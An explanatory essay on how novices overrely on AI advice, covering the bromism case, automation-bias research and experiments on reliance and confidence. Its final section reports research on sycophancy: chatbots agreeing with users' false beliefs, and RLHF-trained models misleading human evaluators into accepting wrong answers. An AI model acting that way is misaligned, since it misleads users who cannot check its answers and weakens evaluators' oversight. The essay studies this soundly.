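# Overreliance on AI advice when the user cannot tell what they do not know

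## What it means to rely on advice you cannot check

Overreliance on AI advice means acting on an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. Research on the problem began with pilots and plant operators, who knew their trade and had instruments in front of them. Chatbots now give advice on medicine, law, tax and engineering to people who cannot recognise a bad answer. These people are novices, meaning that they lack the knowledge to judge an answer in the field at hand, whether it comes from a machine or a human, and however expert they are elsewhere. A heart surgeon, for example, is a novice in pension law. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, also does harm, sometimes more than overreliance does.

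One medical case shows the novice's position in some detail, and how little anyone may be able to establish afterwards about the advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to leave, and the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood tests showed high chloride, which did not fit his other results. With help from the poison control department, the doctors worked out that the test was registering bromide, a chemically similar ion, as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

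As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that everything he found dealt with reducing sodium. He decided to cut out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, in place of salt. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

Nobody but the patient saw what ChatGPT told him. The doctors had no log of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, both since superseded. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, though according to the case report this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among the answers. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to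 know. Their test makes it plausible that he got a similar reply but cannot show that he did. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported as fact that the chatbot had suggested the swap, which is more than the evidence supports. In Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), a psychiatrist complained that the press had sensationalised the story and recalled an earlier patient who had poisoned himself with six or seven bottles a day of a bromide stomach remedy, with no AI involved.

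The man had studied nutrition in college, which taught him enough to design the experiment but not enough to see what was wrong with it. If the reply concerned cleaning, it was true, and the mistake was applying it to his diet. So "wrong advice" has to mean advice that is wrong for the use the person makes of it. Asked about the case, a spokesperson for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on the output as their sole source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. That is sensible, but a novice still has to find a second source and judge between the two.

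### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance: the user gives up a right answer and may not find another |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the user acts on the error | Correct rejection: the user avoids this error but still needs an answer |

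Where a person's decisions fall in the table depends on both their general readiness to accept advice and their discrimination, which is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything and someone who rejects everything are at opposite extremes of readiness, but neither discriminates at all. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell them apart. The survey *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a user who follows every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well, but is complying with the system rather than relying on it appropriately.

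In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers. Participants saw a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers had chosen the pool of cars so that the verdict was right three times in four. Participants accepted a correct verdict in about 54% of all decisions and rejected a correct one in 21% (underreliance). They accepted a wrong verdict in 15% (overreliance) and rejected a wrong one in 10%. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one.

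Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw an explanation, or the model's separate judgements from the photographs and from the technical data, or all of these. People with the fullest display got 66.9% of cars right, against 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict, mostly because they agreed with the model more often. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though the difference in rejecting wrong advice was not statistically significant in a comparison across all four displays. Mishra and colleagues count the overall gain as more appropriate reliance because they measure reliance by the share of correct decisions. The gain does not meet the stricter definition, and they also conclude that the richer displays did not help people tell good advice from bad.

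The table only works for questions that have a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Advice on whether to leave a marriage, for example, does not fit in any of the four cells.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the chatbot

In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators need more training after a plant is automated than before. The machinery does the routine work, while the operator has to watch it, which is tiring, and step in when it fails, which is hard for someone who no longer practises. In the following decade, psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits used the term "automation bias" for one way this supervision fails, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence.

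Overreliance can lead to errors of commission, such as when a crew shuts down a healthy engine on a false fire warning while the other gauges read normal. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as when an operator misses a falling pressure because no alarm sounded. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the late 1990s for the view that people are especially likely to default to the machine when they know it generally outperforms them and they are short of time.

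The concept of automation bias applies imperfectly to chatbots because it presupposes that contrary evidence is within reach. A pilot with automation bias neglects gauges that she can read, but the man with the sodium bromide had no equivalent to consult. A novice can overrely on advice without any bias, simply because nothing he can see contradicts the answer. Telling him to pay more attention, a reasonable instruction in a cockpit, may therefore not help.

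Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets and found that people mostly kept their own answer when an AI disagreed with it. The datasets contained over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that ranged from skin cancer and colonoscopy images to deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

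To separate readiness from discrimination, Berger and colleagues borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well an observer picks a signal out of noise. Following right advice counts as a hit, following wrong advice as a false alarm. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

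and the general tendency to accept or reject is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where a positive c means a leaning towards rejection. Put in the average rates, 34% hits and 20% false alarms, and d′ comes to about 0.4 (zero is no discrimination at all) and c to about 0.6. People discriminated weakly and leaned towards rejecting advice.

The advice in these studies came mostly from narrow classifiers that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and people had formed an opinion before they saw it. A novice who asks a chatbot about something they have no view on has no first answer to stick to, so the reluctance to change one's mind may well not carry over, though the difficulty of telling good advice from bad probably does.

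### Answers the user can check at once, later or never

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repair work as a typical example. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, compares such services with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it.

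Answers from an AI differ in how easily a user can check them. A novice who asks for a short program to rename some files can run it on copies and look at the result, although a successful run shows only that the program worked on those files. A user has to wait until the end of the quarter to check a sales forecast, and even then a single outcome is little evidence of whether "70% likely" was a good estimate. A patient may never learn whether a medical treatment was necessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that customers can see whether a problem has gone away, but if it has, they cannot tell whether they got the right treatment or more than they needed. For example, a driver whose car runs well with a new engine may not know whether the old one needed replacing.

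Whether and when someone can check an answer depends on who is asking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. There may be other reasons for the gap, but we would expect one if people who can judge a diagnosis receive fewer unnecessary operations. Similarly, a pharmacist could have checked the sodium bromide answer immediately, while the man could check it only later, by falling ill.

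The economists' models are mainly about cheating. A seller knows what the customer needs and profits by supplying too little, supplying too much, or charging for work not done. A chatbot normally has no repair to sell, and when it gives a wrong answer, there may be nobody who knows the right one and is hiding it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the same economic model to language models that act as the expert, and the outcome depends on what the language model maximises. If customers can see that it maximises the combined payoff of both sides, they should expect no undertreatment, since that reduces the combined payoff. They could still be overcharged, because overcharging only moves money from one side to the other. Removing the motive to cheat does not remove honest error, though. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with an old remedy for that, which is asking the mechanic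 to put the replaced part in the trunk. The customer then has evidence that does not depend on the mechanic's word, provided they can tell whether the part was broken.

### When suspicion makes results worse

Suppose that a question has one right answer, that all mistakes are equally bad, and that a user who rejects the advice then answers alone. Let p be how often the AI is right, a how often the user accepts right advice, and r how often the user rejects wrong advice. Let q₁ be how often the user's own answer is right after rejecting right advice, and q₂ the same after rejecting wrong advice. Then

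accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)q₁] + (1 − p)·r·q₂

The part with p covers cases where the AI is right. The user either accepts the advice, or rejects it and sometimes finds a right answer anyway. The part with (1 − p) covers cases where the AI is wrong and the user can succeed only by rejecting the advice and then getting the answer right unaided.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 95% of its right answers, rejects 20% of its wrong ones, and is right half the time when answering alone. Then p = 0.9, a = 0.95, r = 0.2 and q₁ = q₂ = 0.5. Right advice contributes 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.8775 to the user's accuracy, and wrong advice contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, for a total of 88.75%. Accepting everything would have given 90%. The user is four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but their scrutiny still lowers their accuracy. If they rejected 60% of the wrong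 answers, with everything else unchanged, their accuracy would be 90.75%, slightly better than accepting everything.

The break-even point comes from subtracting p, the score for always following:

gain = (1 − p)·r·q₂ − p(1 − a)(1 − q₁)

The first term represents the AI's errors that the user catches and corrects, and the term subtracted from it represents the right answers that the user rejects and fails to recover. When q₁ and q₂ are both one half, the gain is positive only if the user rejects wrong advice more than p/(1 − p) times as often as right advice. The more accurate the AI is, the better the user must be at telling wrong advice from right for second-guessing to help. The ratio must exceed 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

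In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a right answer always makes someone wrong and rejecting a wrong one always makes them right, so q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1. With the AI right 75% of the time, the ratio to beat is therefore three. The car appraisers who saw only the verdict reached a ratio of about 1.4, and those who saw the fullest display reached about 1.6. Neither group came near the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

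Outside yes-or-no questions, q₂ may be lower than one would hope, because questions the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in the ten datasets where one person disagreed with the AI, and consulted a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong.

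Plain suspicion raises r, but it lowers a as well. A user who rejects one answer in five at random, with the same 90% adviser and the same coin-toss ability, ends up at 82%. The experiment in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) shows a milder version. It cast the AI as a devil's advocate, and overreliance fell while underreliance rose, whether the AI was performing well or badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly keeps two losses apart: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the loss from failing to tell one case from another. A warning label can act on the first of these losses. To reduce the loss from poor discrimination, a check has to bring in information that the user did not have, and that comes out differently when the advice is wrong than when it is right. The part in the trunk does this. (Estimating a and r for real users is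 a job of its own, which the section on measurement takes up.)

### The case for simply following

All this is a serious argument for deference. If a novice cannot discriminate at all, they reject right and wrong advice equally often. With q₁ and q₂ both equal to some q, the gain is positive only when q is greater than p, so rejecting advice at random helps only someone whose own answers are better than the adviser's. By definition, a novice with a competent adviser is hardly ever in that position. Without further information, the novice does best to accept every answer, as people do with their doctors without being called biased. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the novice will overrely one time in ten, and each of those occasions will look foolish afterwards, but the policy is still sound.

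The data lend the argument some support. On the fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and Berger and colleagues conclude that simply taking more of the AI's advice would have helped people considerably. A rough calculation from their averages for all ten datasets suggests that when person and AI disagreed, people who made the final decision were right about half the time. If they had always followed the AI in those cases, they would have been right about 62% of the time.

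I find this convincing when p is known, but a novice seldom knows it. A published accuracy figure is an average over many questions, and the AI may do much worse on the kind of question the novice is asking. The wording of the question can also change p, because chatbots sometimes agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The AI is sometimes less accurate than the people it advises, as on book reviews, where the people scored 88% and the AI 84%.

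The assumption that all mistakes are equally bad matters more. Suppose that advice is right with probability p, that following right advice brings a benefit B, that following wrong advice does harm H, and that declining to act changes nothing. Following the advice is then worthwhile only if p·B is greater than (1 − p)·H. For an adviser that is right 90% of the time, H must be less than nine times B. If H is greater than that, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong does better to decline, provided that doing nothing is safe. It often isn't, as with a spreading infection or a tax deadline. But the man who wanted to avoid chloride stood to gain little even if his plan had been sound, and he could have gone on eating ordinary salt.

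## Recognising that you cannot judge the answer

Someone who knows they are a novice can weigh the adviser's record against the harm a mistake could do, and then decide whether to follow the advice. Many people don't realise they are novices, because spotting an error often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter ending his lease, and the letter ignores a deadline by which the landlord must receive it. He would notice the omission only if he knew about the deadline, in which case he could have included it himself.

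People who lack a skill can sometimes still judge its results. Someone who cannot bake can tell that a cake is bad by tasting it, without judging the recipe. But when the result of following advice comes too late or never, a novice can only judge the advice itself.

People working on something beyond their knowledge usually get some warning, because the reading is slow, the sources contradict each other, and many terms need looking up. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals of difficulty, and people, especially novices, then tend to accept an answer instead of verifying it. For example, a tenant who asks an AI for a letter gets it in seconds, in good legal English, and reading it easily feels much like understanding it.

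How far a well-written answer ought to raise his confidence is a question of probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(reads this well, if right) / P(reads this well, if wrong)

A human adviser who does not know the answer tends to hesitate, so fluent advice from a person may well be evidence that the advice is right. If a chatbot writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, the quality of its writing should not affect the reader's confidence in the answer. A tenant who has a chatbot write a letter for him can still trust the letter on the strength of the chatbot's general record. If he has reason to think that it gets such letters right 80% of the time, he can be 80% confident in this one, but clear writing gives him no reason to be more confident than that.

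### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who are bad at a task overestimate their performance more than others do, because they lack the skill needed to recognise their mistakes. They also argued that the best performers underestimate their own performance. The usual evidence for this "Dunning-Kruger effect" is a chart that sorts people into quarters by test score and compares each quarter's actual and estimated scores.

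Critics object that the chart would look much the same even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. People generally rate themselves as better than average, which raises everyone's estimates. Regression to the mean also contributes. A very low score is partly bad luck, and people cannot allow for bad luck they did not notice, so their estimates lie closer to the average than their scores do. The same is true of very high scores, which are partly good luck.

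Let m be the average score, b the average overestimate across everybody, and k the number of points by which estimates rise for each extra point scored. If the relation is roughly a straight line, people who scored x overestimate on average by

b + (1 − k)(m − x)

Whenever k is below 1, the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. Suppose the average score on a 20-question test is 10 and everyone guesses that they scored 13. People who scored 5 then overestimate by 8 points, and people who scored 15 underestimate by 2. A chart of these guesses against scores shows the full Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though nobody has more insight than anybody else.

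*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites this objection alongside large studies that replicated the pattern in verbal and logical reasoning. A statistical artefact would also appear in every study, so these replications do not settle the matter. Better evidence would be that low scorers' estimates track their performance less closely than high scorers' do.

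This dispute has limited relevance to someone deciding whether to trust advice. The critics question whether unskilled people judge themselves less accurately than skilled people do. Their criticism does not remove the general overestimate b, nor does it solve the problem of the tenant, who lacks one fact about leases that a brilliant surgeon may also lack.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

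Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to an AI's answers affects whether people admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with access to Step 3.5 Flash, an AI model from StepFun. They chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, to rule out sensible use of a good adviser as an explanation for the results.

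In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond about one time in ten. Study 1b removed that problem by showing those who asked for help one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. Studies 2 to 4 reused these answers and added a payment rule for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Study 3 restated the rule with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it, as AI summaries now do above search results.

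| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
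| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" nearly disappeared in every experiment. The researchers counted blank replies and random typing as "I don't know" and any attempt, even a tentative "green?", as an answer, so some participants may have copied the AI's answer while doubting it. Study 2, in which the researchers also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, suggests that most did not doubt it much. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 among those working alone and 75.9 among those with AI, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Because the group with AI gave fewer right answers in total, some of its members must have got questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

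Payment made people slightly more careful. Participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. With AI, the share of correct answers rose by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments. AI users also answered "I don't know" more often in Studies 3 and 4, by about six points, but not in Study 2, where participants read the payment rule only once, at the start.

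The researchers had predicted in advance that payment would restore "I don't know" answers among people working alone and do less for people with AI. This prediction failed in all three experiments. Where payment increased these answers at all, it did so by similar amounts in both groups. The increase was still far too small. In the paid half of Study 4, people with AI lost about 6.5 cents per question under the payment rule, while people without AI lost less than one cent (a rough calculation that treats correct answers as a share of all six questions).

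It is also unclear whether payment made anyone better at telling right advice from wrong. When nearly all the advice is wrong, a person who rejects it at random scores better than one who accepts it, so the gain could come from greater suspicion of all advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain their results, since the advice was wrong. But the participants could not see that it was wrong. Someone who had no idea about the turtle but believed that AI models usually get film questions right had good reason to give the model's answer, and a confidence of 76 would fit an adviser who is right three times in four. The experiments also had no group that got wrong answers from a friend or a film guide, so part of the effect may come from having any answer at all. The effect of payment is harder to explain by trust alone, because a few cents led some people to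 consult the AI less and override it more. This suggests that they had doubts they would not otherwise have acted on.

The researchers used trivia questions and picked a model that would fail on them. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all got the hardest question wrong (which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy) but were often right on the others. If people had used one of those models, accepting its answers just as readily might have raised their scores. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether "I don't know" would become as rare among people using an AI that is usually right.

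The results also support the suspicion that stubbornness like that of Berger's participants does little to protect novices, because many people have no opinion to defend on a question such as the hairstyle of a minor film character.

### Cognitive surrender

Thinking harder does not help people judge an AI's answer about a film they have never seen. But in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people followed wrong AI answers even on puzzles that most adults could solve with a minute's thought. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

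Their puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind first and a right one that takes some work. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions and could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one on the others, always with a short explanation.

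In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to AI got 71.0% right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on about half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a discrimination (d′) of about 0.6 and a leaning (c) of about −1.1 on the previous section's measures. They told right advice from wrong slightly better than the participants in Berger's datasets, but leaned heavily towards accepting advice, whereas Berger's participants leaned towards rejecting it. Part of the difference may be because they had chosen to ask the AI.

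Shaw and Nave count a case as "surrender" when someone opens the chat and follows its wrong answer, but the word implies more than their experiment measured. The wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and more than half the answers given without AI were wrong. Some participants must have thought the answer was 10 cents before the chatbot confirmed it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with wrong advice is a better measure of the harm than the 80% who followed that advice.

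Time pressure lowered accuracy both with and without AI. In the second experiment, 485 people had either unlimited time or 30 seconds per question. On a question without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% where the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% where it was wrong. People under time pressure therefore did much better with correct advice than without AI, and much worse with incorrect advice. The researchers found no reliable sign that time pressure changed how selectively people followed the AI.

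The third experiment, with 450 people, is the most encouraging. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. When they opened the chat, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). Discrimination, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. Their judgement improved, since greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of the right answers as well.

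Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback only together, so either could have caused the improvement. Participants learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, and they could find those mistakes in the puzzles because anyone can add up two prices. A novice with a question about pension law may have neither advantage. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in the group given both money and feedback, from 64.2% without AI to 45.5% when the AI was available and wrong.

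Across all 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to. These are correlations, and they do little to help someone tell whether they can judge a particular answer.

### Confidence in the answer, the adviser or oneself

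People's confidence gave them little warning of bad advice in two of Shaw and Nave's experiments. In the first, average confidence was 77% with access to AI and 65% without, and it did not fall significantly as people met more wrong answers from the AI. In the third, people rated their confidence after every question and were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct.

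These ratings do not show whether people had come to think better of the AI or of themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked about each separately in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Their participants planned events such as a camping trip and an office retreat, and could draw on a plan from GPT-4. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the plan, and requested it for 81% of events. They did so more often when they had little confidence in their own planning, as one would hope.

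Participants in the first study chose whether to receive the advice, which made cause and effect hard to separate, so a second study of 300 people assigned it at random. People who received the advice became more confident in the AI. The evidence that they also became more confident in themselves is weak, because it rests on one statistical interaction that only just reached significance (p = .042). There was no overall difference in self-confidence between the groups, and the advice had no effect on how confident people felt about a later event they planned alone. In the first study, self-confidence had risen more among people who declined the advice.

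The more useful finding is that people with AI advice were more likely to miss steps that the advice left out. The researchers had secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans, which gave them the same kind of fault as the tenant's letter. In the random study, people without advice included 25% of the removed steps in their own plans, and people with advice included 18%. In the first study, the researchers removed one step per plan, and people included it in 30% of the plans they wrote without advice and 15% of those they wrote with it. People with advice still wrote fuller plans overall. In the random study, their plans covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, against 44% for people without advice, as scored by a language model. A long and sensible list seems to stop people from asking what else belongs on it.

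Fernandes and colleagues tested how well people judge their own results in two experiments. In the first, 246 people answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. The second experiment offered a bonus for an accurate estimate and added a group without AI. People with AI still overestimated their scores, getting 13.3 right and estimating 17.1.

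In the second experiment, people without AI scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6, overestimating by 3.9 points, while people with AI overestimated by 3.8. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. This does not support the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which Aalto University, where several of the researchers work, gave its announcement of these findings. Part of the error may also come from overestimating the AI rather than oneself. After the first experiment, participants guessed on average that the AI alone would have got 17.7 questions right, when it got 13.7. People with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their own scores slightly more.

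The researchers also concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanishes with AI, and Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. In the raw scores from the first experiment, however, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. The formula given earlier, with the paper's averages, spreads and correlation, predicts 4.8 and 1.7, so a general overestimate and regression to the mean are enough to produce the difference. The researchers based their claim that the effect vanishes on a statistical model that separates people's bias from the noise in their self-assessment. In that model, only people without AI showed the extra noise.

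Overestimation is not universal either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. Every group underestimated on average, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a point, with no significant difference between those who had worked with AI and those who had not. What the experiments support fairly well is narrower than the headlines. An AI answer makes people more confident in what they then say, and that confidence says little about whether the answer is right. The evidence that AI also inflates people's opinion of their own abilities is weak. (Each experiment covered only a short period of use, so none of them can show whether people lose abilities over months of relying on AI, which a later section takes up.)

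### Tests to run on yourself

A few short exercises can help people find out whether they can judge an answer, which is different from finding out whether the answer is right.

Before asking the AI, users can write down their own answer and how confident they are in it, from 0 to 100. "I don't know" counts as an answer. Some indirect evidence supports this test. Colombatto's participants thought of the missing steps more often without seeing a plan, so a list written beforehand should preserve some points that the AI leaves out. This is an inference, because her studies compared people with and without advice and did not test people who wrote a plan before seeing the advice.

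The written number is also useful. If it was 10 before the chatbot replied and is 80 now, something other than the arrival of an answer should explain the change. The user might have looked up a rule that the answer quotes, or have good evidence of the chatbot's record on such questions. If the only reason is that the answer sounded right, the number should come down.

Writing an answer first has a drawback, because people who already have a view tend to keep it, as Berger's participants did even when the AI was right. The first answer is there to compare with the AI's, and someone who starts defending it is relying on the AI too little.

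The next step is to name something that would show the answer to be wrong, if possible before reading it. This test rests on reasoning alone. An observation can count for or against an answer only if it would probably be different if the answer were wrong. For the bat and ball, the test is to add up the prices. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and together they cost $1.20, which is too much. For the tenant, it might be a notice period in his lease that differs from the one in the letter. Someone who cannot name anything that would show the answer to be wrong has learned that they cannot judge it, however clear it seems. It is better to do this without the chatbot's help, because the chatbot may go along with whatever the question assumes, as the next section explains.

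After reading an answer, a user can close the window and explain on paper why it is right. Having to reproduce the steps should expose any the user accepted without thinking them through. Dolan connects the overestimates in Fernandes's experiments with an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation leaves people thinking they understand more than they do. One of the researchers suggests, on Aalto University's page, that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning further. The experiments did not test this, so the case for the exercise rests on reasoning.

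Explaining an answer can reveal gaps in understanding but can miss a coherent mistake. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide could probably have explained his reasoning well enough: chloride is harmful, and bromide can replace it. A stricter version of the exercise requires explaining why the answer applies to one's own case. The bromide substitution would have failed that test because it was probably meant for cleaning.

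A second confidence rating is worth writing down at this point, although it is only a weak guide. In Fernandes's first experiment, people's confidence distinguished a right answer from a wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rating can help users decide which of several answers to check first, but it is not reliable enough to justify accepting any of them unchecked.

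Advice can still be useful to someone who fails these tests. People in Fernandes's second experiment did clearly better with AI than without, although they overrated their results. They would probably have lost much of that gain if they had rejected every answer they could not explain. A person who fails should look for a check that does not depend on understanding the answer, or for a better adviser. If neither is available, they have to decide whether to follow the advice based on the adviser's record and how harmful a mistake would be.

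## Asking so that the AI does not simply agree with you

Novices can still affect how likely a chatbot is to answer correctly, because its answer depends on a question's wording as well as its subject. People often reveal the answer they expect, and the chatbot may then support it even if it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or approving of the user more than the facts warrant. People also leave out facts because they do not know those facts matter. A tenant who writes "I gave proper notice, so I don't owe another month, do I?" has revealed the answer he expects and left out what his lease requires.

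### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. The chatbot then produces many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

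The facts enter this process only through the people who compare the answers. Suppose a user believes something false, one answer corrects the belief, and the other agrees with it. Let v be the share of raters who can check the facts and therefore choose the correction, and let t be the share of the remaining raters who choose it anyway. The correction then wins this share of comparisons:

v + (1 − v)t

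If 40% of raters can check the answers and choose the correction, and a quarter of the others also prefer it, the correction wins 55% of the time and training favours it. If only 30% can check, the correction wins 47.5% of the time and training favours the agreeing answer. The numbers are invented, but they show how honest raters can reward agreement on subjects that are hard to check.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer predict that people will prefer it. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from training data collected by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots. GPT-4 labeled the pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed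 an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful answers.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected them with persuasive answers that agreed. The test was severe because they picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured agreement 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them, and they probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

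Sycophancy has causes other than RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. When they used the preference model to select among a chatbot's answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted more wrong output from small models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, and people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

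This result may come from faults in the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code, including inputs that the software had cut short. A model that doesn't receive the text it needs has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and switched to a newer model, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They reran only one of the three set-ups and say their evidence is not comprehensive. Still, the original experiment is now weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

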